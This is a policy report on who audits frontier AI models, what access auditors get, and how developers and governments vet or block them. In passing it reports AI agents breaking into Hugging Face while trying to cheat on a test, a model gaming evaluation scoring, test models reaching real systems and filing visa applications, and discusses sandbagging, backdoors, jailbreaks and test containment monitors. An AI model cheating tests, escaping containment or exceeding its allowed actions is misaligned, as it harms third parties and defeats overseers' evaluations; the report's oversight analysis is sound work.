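# Access and Security Clearance for Independent Auditors of AI Systems

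## Who audits AI systems, what they need to see, and who can refuse them

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of its developer's claims about its safety, by a person or organization outside the company that built it. This report covers audits of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and run. Anyone can try the finished product, but most other evidence about its safety, such as earlier versions, training records, incident logs and staff knowledge, stays inside the company, and auditors see it only if someone grants them access.

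### The auditors and their work

A few dozen organisations worldwide audit AI systems, according to an estimate by Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The best known are research groups. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what models can do and investigates incidents, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and Transluce's work includes studying how well developers' own tests detect deception. Such groups "mostly operate as nonprofits", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Commercial firms have begun to join them. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an auditor who works inside a developer for weeks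 or months with access to internal systems and staff.

Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's December 2026 article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute tested versions without the guardrails used in the public release, which an ordinary customer could not have done. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. A government institute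 may therefore learn a good deal that outsiders never hear about.

These bodies audit different things. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, a developer's claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. An incident investigation starts with something that went wrong, and METR's proposed method for one includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Other audits cover a whole company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

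Auditors need different material for each kind of work. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, listed documentation, data, code and models as the minimum for a comprehensive evaluation. It added the software needed to run a model in its normal setting and, in some cases, information about how the company makes design, testing and deployment decisions.

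### Three levels of access to a model

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale to fill this gap. It separates how far an auditor can get into the model, how much the developer tells the auditor about it, and how long the auditor has, then combines the three into access levels AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the level below.

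| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black box") | Prompts and outputs, including the model's written reasoning; versions from several points in training; versions without safety training; a switch for the safety filters | System prompt and tools; sensitive topics in the training data; safeguards and their measured performance; brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
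| AL2 ("grey box") | Further training of the model on the auditor's own data; control over how the model selects its words; the probability it gives to each word | Detailed settings and tool configurations; a full description of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 ("white box") | The model's internal states, to read and to alter; training towards goals that the auditor sets; direct tests of the safety filters | Composition of the training data; complete internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

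At AL1, an auditor can find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and dangerous abilities that skilful prompting brings out. Reading the model's reasoning helps the auditor tell whether it is refusing a task or is unable to do it. But an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and the results depend heavily on the auditor's prompting skill. Black-box testing is also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. A clean result at this level therefore does not show that the model is free of these problems.

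AL2 auditors can fine-tune the model (train it further), which can bring out abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove, and so gives a better estimate of the most the model could do. They can also use word probabilities to calculate how likely an output is, which AL1 auditors would have to estimate by repeated sampling. AL2 auditors still cannot look freely inside the model for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) or compare the developer's published results with the full transcripts behind them.

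AL3 makes both of those checks possible. It also carries the largest security risk, because internal states can help someone reconstruct parts of the model. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping the model on its own servers or having the auditor work on site. Most of the evidence for AL3's greater accuracy comes from research with openly published models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access to a closed model. They considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers already.

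Actual access has fallen short of the scale, most clearly in the time evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with two of Anthropic's models in 2025. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026 but got four. Neither case met even AL1's standard for time.

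### Employee-level access

The three levels describe what an auditor can do with a model but leave out most of what an auditor might learn from the company. Employee-level access adds this by giving auditors access comparable to that of the developer's own staff doing similar work. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wrote in October 2026 that experiments on unreleased models would ideally come with an employee's access to code and infrastructure, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's version would let embedded evaluators observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

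Much of what an auditor needs to know comes from talking with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argued in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees tell outsiders what they are missing, and that an evaluator without access to the company's internal messaging hardly counts as an "employee". An auditor at AL3 could study a model's internal states for a month and never hear that an engineer had objected to its launch. An evaluator with an employee's desk and messaging account might hear about the objection on the first day but lack the tools to test whether the engineer was right. OpenAI noted in November 2026 that no common standard sets how much of each kind of access an embedded evaluator should get.

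### Four kinds of permission

An auditor usually goes through a check before seeing any of this. Company vetting is the developer's own check of a person or organisation. It can include a background check, a confidentiality agreement or questions about past employers. The developer decides what counts as a pass, and nobody else has to accept the result.

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person is eligible to see classified information. It does not give an auditor the right to enter a developer's offices. Most of what an auditor wants from a developer is a trade secret rather than a state secret, so an auditor without a clearance can often do the whole job. This changes when a government classifies part of the evidence. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told federal agencies in June 2026 to build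 a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and an auditor would ordinarily need a clearance to see the classified results.

An organisation needs a facility clearance, the equivalent of an individual's security clearance, before it can hold classified material. Without one, even staff who are individually cleared may have nowhere of their own to store or discuss classified documents. In the United States, an organisation also needs a sponsor for its facility clearance, so a small non-profit with no government work depends on someone else to put it forward.

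Need to know is a decision, separate from clearance, that a cleared person requires particular information for a particular task, so someone with the highest clearance can still be refused a given file. Companies also use the phrase for internal rules that involve no government decision. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* relays a report, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that the company moved its research on breaking encryption to a "need to know" basis.

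### Gatekeepers and obstruction

A gatekeeper is whoever can in practice refuse an auditor. The developer is the obvious one because it controls the models, records and staff. A ministry or regulator is also a gatekeeper if auditors need its approval before they start, as is a security agency when the work involves classified information.

A six-person team from a small non-profit might ask to inspect a model eight weeks before its planned launch to find out whether training has taught the model to hide its mistakes.

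The developer might agree on the condition that the team use only a chat window and speak only to three engineers the developer names. The audit goes ahead, but the team cannot answer its question because the evidence is in the training records.

Or suppose the law requires a ministry to register auditors first. An official keeps asking for more forms, and the registration arrives in week ten. Nobody has refused the auditors, but because of the delay they inspect a product that customers have been using for two weeks instead of an unreleased model.

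In a third version, a security agency has classified the results of the model's cyber tests and denies all six people a clearance. This block ends that part of the audit.

A gatekeeper can obstruct an audit in more than one way. A developer can delay it by leaving emails unanswered, and a ministry can attach conditions to its approval. Any of these obstructions amounts to a veto if it stops the audit or leaves it without substance, and no one else can overrule it in time. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade told NPR that outside evaluators frequently get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. On that schedule, a two-week delay has the same effect as a refusal, and an appeal that takes three months comes too late.

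### Checking an auditor and choosing one

Developers have good reason to vet auditors before admitting them. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, and one measure under discussion in October 2026 would stop evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Such a rule tests whether an auditor is safe to admit, and an outsider can read it and predict whether it would exclude a given candidate.

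Choosing auditors is a different power from screening them, because it lets the developer pick the people it prefers from all those who would pass. A developer has this power if it can reject, without giving a reason, a candidate who passes every check.

Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of a research team. If a company rejects someone without giving reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it did so because the person once leaked a document or because they once wrote a hostile article.

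Conflict-of-interest rules can also affect who gets to audit AI systems. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies in their careers. METR discloses that some of its staff have close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. The field is so small that a strict enough rule would disqualify nearly everyone, and whoever granted exceptions would in effect choose the auditors.

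An auditor can also be safe with secrets and still lack independence, and a check designed to protect the developer's secrets would not catch that. Accenture, Faculty's parent, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools in companies. Tom's Guide describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

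### How the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The outside researchers who investigated got a total of six days on site, by Mother Jones' count. In September Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed; *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, dates his pledge to the 12th. On 29 September leading American developers signed a voluntary White House Accord that includes outside auditing. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, CNBC reported. Two of them said it was because of their communications with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors,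 and safety researchers objected that the terms fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. People disagree about who should decide such terms. Some think developers should choose and vet their auditors, some think governments should clear them, and others think auditors should have a right of access that no one can refuse.

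## The case for letting developers choose and vet their auditors

Developers say they welcome outside auditors, but they want to decide who audits them and on what terms. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, sets out this position most fully. It treats outside assessments as a complement to a company's internal safety work rather than a replacement for it. Under this approach, the developer decides when to bring in assessors and how deep their assessments go, based on what it thinks will be most informative. It gives assessors only the information they need, and only after they have shown they can keep it secure.

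OpenAI published similar terms for its outside testers in November 2025. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement and by default get models that OpenAI intends to release. If a test requires more, OpenAI may provide, under strict security measures, a version that answers even harmful requests. OpenAI reviews and approves what testers publish, to protect confidential information and check facts. In its sample contracts, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work and the contract itself. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

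One reason developers give for choosing their own auditors is competence. The Forum wrote that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, that no technical standards exist for it, and that the uneven quality of outside methods calls for "careful assessor selection". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that a poor test can mislead because results depend heavily on how much computing the tester allows and on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have judged the model safer than it was. OpenAI now asks capability testers to run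 at least a baseline through Codex, its own agent software.

This is a good reason to ask auditors for a track record and a full description of their methods, but a weaker reason to let the developer judge them. OpenAI's own examples of careful work come from outsiders. METR, for example, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the figure to about six after its reviewers found that the model had gamed some of the scoring. A developer also has little reason to turn away an auditor whose tests underestimate a dangerous ability.

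In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told Reuters that they wanted less control over reports than its sources had described. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods and conclusions. It keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they know its models and have a working relationship with the company. OpenAI said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. Both companies still chose who carried out the reviews.

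### Trade secrets carried to rivals

An embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its models, how much computing it uses and what it plans to release next, then work for a competitor a few months later. A non-disclosure agreement lets the company sue, but the evaluator would still know the training methods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company shows evaluators material it won't publish, partly because some of the evidence about safety would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Even METR's six embedded staff, who have employee-like access at Anthropic, may not see the architecture of its models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

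This concern is the developers' strongest argument for choosing individual auditors, because so much depends on discretion. METR warns its staff about mistakes that a background check would never reveal, such as naming a confidential project in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room display, or betting on a prediction market about something they know from work. Even confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model reveals information. A developer might reasonably prefer people whose habits it already knows.

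But developers have shared an auditor before. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's risk assessment of February and March 2026. METR reported that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text. These four companies have as much to fear from one another as anyone, yet they all gave the same small organisation access. All four had agreed to work with METR, however, so the exercise is weaker evidence about whether they could safely admit an auditor they had not agreed to. Reuters reported the fear that auditors would leak information to rivals, but cited no auditor who had done so.

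A developer can also reduce the risk with rules that apply to every auditor. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessments. Companies have also discussed having employees observe embedded teams, which would protect secrets but might make staff less willing to talk. It is reasonable to ban an individual from working inside two developers at once, but the same ban on a whole organisation could have prevented METR's four-company exercise, and there are too few auditors for each developer to have its own.

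Trade secrecy is a poor basis for choosing auditors because the secrets are often evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an auditor needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a company's training methods may be both very valuable to a competitor and the reason its model hides mistakes, so turning an auditor away to protect the methods would also hide that reason.

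### Theft through a weakly defended auditor

Auditors may hold credentials for unreleased models, or for versions with the usual safeguards turned off. Anyone who stole those credentials from an auditor could use the model's dangerous abilities, even if the developer's own systems were well defended.

METR had about 30 staff in 2025, so it is a fair test of this worry. In August, METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key from a machine that a researcher had set up outside METR's own infrastructure. The key gave access to publicly available models, and the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key had no spending limit, and because the developer had given METR the credits for free, there was no bill to alert METR to the theft. The researcher had no access to sensitive material.

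The attack in May came closer to exposing sensitive data. METR received a tip that hackers, possibly looking for access to frontier models, were targeting it. Around the same time, it had mistakenly left open a route to a database of unpublished test data, where some sensitive model data had also been stored by accident. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had probed the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything. It considered both incidents near-misses.

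Neither incident involved model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. The company data that METR says it is responsible for protecting consists of keys, model outputs and confidential information. A developer can cancel a stolen key but cannot take back copied weights. Concern about weight theft therefore applies mainly to white-box work, and much less to an auditor who sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers.

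METR had serious protections before either attack. Its policy sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". Only the researchers working on an unreleased model can generate or read its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. New staff go through background checks and practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

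METR also had a *System and Organization Controls Report*, known as a SOC 2 report, in which an outside firm, Insight Assurance, gave its opinion that METR had designed its security controls suitably as of 1 August 2025. This was a Type 1 report, so it assessed the design of the controls on that date and did not test whether they worked over the following months. It covered METR's main evaluation platform but not developer sandboxes or non-production accounts. The machine that attackers reached in March was outside the report's scope, so a developer relying on it would have had no warning of that weakness.

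The incidents are a reason to check auditors' security more strictly and more often than a one-off certificate does. A developer could require auditors to monitor for unusual key use, hire testers to attack their systems regularly and report any breach promptly, and could cut off access when an auditor falls short. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and expanded its monitoring. Any auditor could try to meet such requirements, whether or not the developer approved of its opinions.

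The requirements would still limit who can compete. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, and can afford security engineers. A four-person university group probably couldn't afford them. If developers alone set the requirements, they could make them so strict that only two or three organisations would qualify.

Keeping auditors out also makes it harder to find security flaws. METR's *Updates* also records that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and that another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They found previously unknown vulnerabilities at both companies.

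### Harm caused by the tests

Auditors test a model with its safeguards turned down to find out how much it could help a hacker. In 2026 several of these tests reached real systems. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents, which it traced to a third party's test environment and reviewed with the security company Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported one incident in tests run by Irregular and another in tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute, which also involved an Anthropic model. Meta attributed a similar case to an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

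Anthropic responded by suspending all external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. The suspension lasted "several weeks", Reuters reported, and was over by 31 August. If it began when Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, it lasted about a month at most. Anthropic also briefly paused its internal cyber tests. Irregular paused the evaluations in which its incident had occurred, and the UK institute stopped its related tests.

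Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The test runs in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation. Anthropic works with the tester on any exception for an unreleased model.
- Before starting, the tester checks under close supervision that the model can't escape the environment, and confirms that the task is solvable.
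- Every prompt states which targets and actions are allowed.
- A live monitor watches the model, alerts a person if it goes out of bounds and ends the test.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. On 4 August, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents.

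The danger justifies strict conditions on anyone who runs such a test, but Anthropic's conditions are all about how to run the test. A research group that has criticised Anthropic for years could meet them as well as a friendly contractor could.

Choosing the testers had not prevented the incidents either. OpenAI described Irregular as one of its testing partners, and Meta was already working with the company it blamed. Keeping the tests in-house would not have been enough, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own evaluation. Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

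Developers do have a strong claim to one power, that of stopping a dangerous test immediately. Nobody should have to wait for a regulator's approval while a model is attacking a stranger's website. The problem is that the developer also decides how long the pause lasts. Outside evaluators often see a model so shortly before its release that after a pause of several weeks, it could be too late for their findings to affect the launch. In August Anthropic had a good reason to pause external testing and restarted it once it had new rules, but a developer with a worse reason could use the same power to release a model that no outsider had tested for hacking.

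### Responsibility for whoever comes in

The developer will probably get the blame if an auditor causes harm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced its partnership with Faculty, says that embedded evaluators would not reduce the company's own accountability: "The safety of our models remains our responsibility". After the July incidents, Anthropic itself began contacting the three affected organisations, and neither of the first two it reached had noticed anything. Although the earliest incident had happened in someone else's test environment, Rep. Casar's office then pressed Anthropic in a letter about why it had gone undetected for roughly three months. On this view, the developer should decide which auditors to let in because it has to answer for any damage they cause.

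The argument has some merit, but there is little evidence of a *legal* burden. A congressman's letter puts political pressure on Anthropic but does not make it liable for a contractor's mistake. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That break-in came from OpenAI's own testing and involved no outside auditor.

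Developers can also pass on much of the responsibility by contract. OpenAI's sample terms already require testers to take all reasonably necessary steps to protect its confidential information, and a contract could also require insurance or payment for damage. The responsibility argument would be much stronger if a law forced a developer to admit an auditor and then held the developer liable for that auditor's mistakes. Such a law could avoid this unfairness by making the auditor liable instead.

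Responsibility also gives developers a motive to choose badly, because a company that expects lawsuits over its safety record has reason to prefer an auditor who finds little or publishes slowly. Even a well-meaning developer may not know which auditor it needs. Anthropic later wrote that its own pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) as severe as the July incidents revealed. If the company's tests missed the problem, its staff may also have trouble recognising an outside auditor who would catch it.

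A developer's power to choose its auditors can influence them even if it never turns anyone away. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and they stood by their findings. They also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

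## The case for government vetting and cleared auditors

An auditor who depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to soften a report. One remedy is to give the most sensitive audits to government bodies or government-cleared private auditors. As of December 2026, the United States and the United Kingdom test models with their own staff, and the US government keeps most of its process secret.

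### Which audits call for a public body

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) worked out a three-step method for deciding who should audit what. They based it on nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, including aircraft certification, medical software approval and nuclear plant cybersecurity.

The method's first step is to assess how critical an audit is. An audit is more critical if it involves sensitive information, if checking the company's claims is expensive, if the risks are uncertain, or if a failure could badly hurt outsiders. The second step is to assess efficiency, meaning who already has, or could build, the staff, expertise and access to do the work. Efficiency matters more when an audit is less critical. The last step is to match auditors to each kind of audit and to each part of the job: designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging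 it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three parts. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

The method, applied to AI, directly involves public bodies in safety-critical tests of models, especially grey-box and white-box tests. Private auditors under public oversight could handle most black-box tests, as well as audits of a company's governance and security.

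This supports government involvement more clearly than it supports security clearances. Secrecy is only one of the four things that make an audit critical, and the other three are mainly reasons to want an auditor who is independent of the developer. Stein and colleagues accept that "publicly-appointed auditors" could provide that independence. For example, a regulator could pick a private firm from a pool without classifying anything. The study describes how governments divide the work in other industries but does not measure whether the division produces better audits.

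It also sets a demanding standard for governments. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI.

### Tests that depend on classified knowledge

A tester checking whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon has to recognise correct answers, which may be state secrets. The questions alone could show an adversary which steps the government considers hardest. Only people with clearances could write or mark such a test, so a developer that wants one done has to involve a government.

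A similar argument applies to hacking. Hickok (2026) criticizes the American arrangement in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but she explains that its cyber benchmark is classified because adversaries could otherwise work out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

Developers say government expertise has helped them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US government's testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought an attacker couldn't exploit the vulnerabilities, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using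 and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The UK institute got deeper access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

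Both cases are good evidence that government testers can be skilled and that developers will give them access to their systems. They are weaker evidence that auditors need clearances. OpenAI credited the two bodies' expertise in national security, but it mentioned no classified information, and the methods it described came from cybersecurity and machine learning, where private auditors also work.

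The argument from classified knowledge is therefore strong, but only for a small set of tests.

### Auditors as targets for foreign spies

A foreign intelligence service that wanted a developer's secrets might find it easier to recruit an auditor than to break into the company. A developer can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but a clearance investigation can also draw on government intelligence about the applicant's contacts abroad, which the developer can't search.

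Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said in October 2026 that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were both "realities", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He spoke after the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Clayton did not say that a state was behind it, and the accused was not an auditor.

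A clearance also addresses only part of the risk, because cleared researchers could have made the same errors that led to METR's two security incidents in 2025. Moving the work into government creates a new target. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

### Answering to the public

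The remaining reason to prefer public bodies is democratic accountability. They answer to ministers or a president, whom voters can remove, and legislators can summon their officials to explain themselves. An auditor chosen by a developer answers to its own board and, in practice, to the developer. Stein and colleagues also cite auditing research that found private auditors do poor work when they have conflicts of interest with the companies they audit.

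Voters and legislators can hold a testing body to account only if they know what it did. Hickok objects that Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Clearances can make this problem worse. Suppose a cleared auditor reads classified test results and realises that a developer's public safety claims are wrong. The auditor can tell the government, but can't put those results in a public report, so the developer's customers may never find out. An uncleared auditor who reached the same conclusion from ordinary company records could at least try to publish it.

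### How Executive Order 14409 works

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the group behind the American arrangement as led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts communications and protects government systems. The White House order of 2 June 2026 formally gave the task jointly to the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. But the NSA's director has the most important power, which is to decide, after consulting others, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

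The order sets out a process that developers can choose to join:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
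3. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end with a limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. The government's access to a model is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The order also rules out using this process to create a mandatory license for new models.

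In practice the process has looked less voluntary. According to De Mooy, by early August the government had used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before a wider launch. *What Should Be Done*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional by a writer who previously worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the result de facto licensing. Companies have a strong reason to volunteer after seeing the government shut down a competitor's product.

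According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organizations had approved access, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. These organizations are meant to use the models for defence, so we can infer little from their approval about who could audit one. But the list shows how much discretion the government has. The order creates no right enforceable in court, so an organization left off the list could not sue based on the order alone.

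The order gives outside auditors no role and doesn't mention security clearances. The closest it comes is a provision for sharing the government's assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". A researcher who received one would learn the government's conclusions but would not gain access to the model.

### What has happened since August 2026

Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the framework had met its 1 August deadline but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

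The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relayed an Axios report, based on three unnamed sources, that the framework covers only closed models, which developers do not publish for download. The models would sit in secure environments during the 30-day review, and the company's own employees would have limited use of them. Nobody has officially confirmed this account. If it is right, an embedded evaluator with employee-level access could lose much of that access too, during the last weeks when a finding might still affect the release.

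The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

According to CNBC, the White House Accord, the voluntary September agreement, gave outside auditors a role but did not specify how to fund them, what access they would have or whom they would report to.

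The administration became firmer in October. It would require AI companies to report security incidents, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Anthropic had just told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government form. The Super Intelligence Force called reporting a national security obligation, but its statement gave no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The rule may give the government more information about incidents, but it does not give auditors access to investigate them.

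As of December 2026, there appears to be no public requirement that outside auditors hold a clearance. The unpublished framework could contain such a requirement, and an auditor outside the government would have no way to check.

### The American and British testing bodies

CAISI would be the obvious home for a civilian version of this work. It is part of the Commerce Department, outside the intelligence agencies, and tests models under voluntary agreements. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in addition to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway doubts its independence because it depends on developers' consent and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

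CAISI has also had a turbulent year. It hired a director in April, and the administration fired him within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. His replacement resigned after a few months. As of 8 November, the head of CAISI's parent institute was its acting director. In June, Hyperdimensional wrote that senior administration officials had dismissed the director hired in April, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. It added that CAISI's staff had "reportedly" been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm about hacking, and could not communicate with other agencies. The stop-work order remains unconfirmed, as the post named no source for it.

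The center stopped publishing its safety research too. De Mooy relayed a report that, days after the June order, the administration told the center to stop issuing public assessments. Congress began asking for an explanation in August. Around the same time, the center was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as the administration replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language.

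CAISSI is also moving closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's account that three senior CAISSI officials would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think the move could bring the center more influence and money.

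It would benefit from the money because its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If it hired 200 people, the low end of what Stein and colleagues envisioned, spending the entire budget on staff would provide $50,000 per person and leave nothing for computing.

The UK's AI Security Institute is the stronger example of a government auditor. It has a larger budget, and its work with OpenAI in 2025 showed that a public body can get better access than many private auditors have. The institute is part of a government department, so its staff go through government checks before they start work. OpenAI's account of the collaboration does not specify which clearances, if any, the testers held. Government employment did not rule out accidents, since one of the incidents that OpenAI reported in summer 2026 happened during the institute's testing.

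The institute also relies on agreements with developers. Its tests of OpenAI's safeguards were voluntary, as were CAISI's. A developer could still try to keep either body away from a particular model, although refusing a government is politically riskier than refusing a non-profit with 30 staff.

### Secrecy without published criteria

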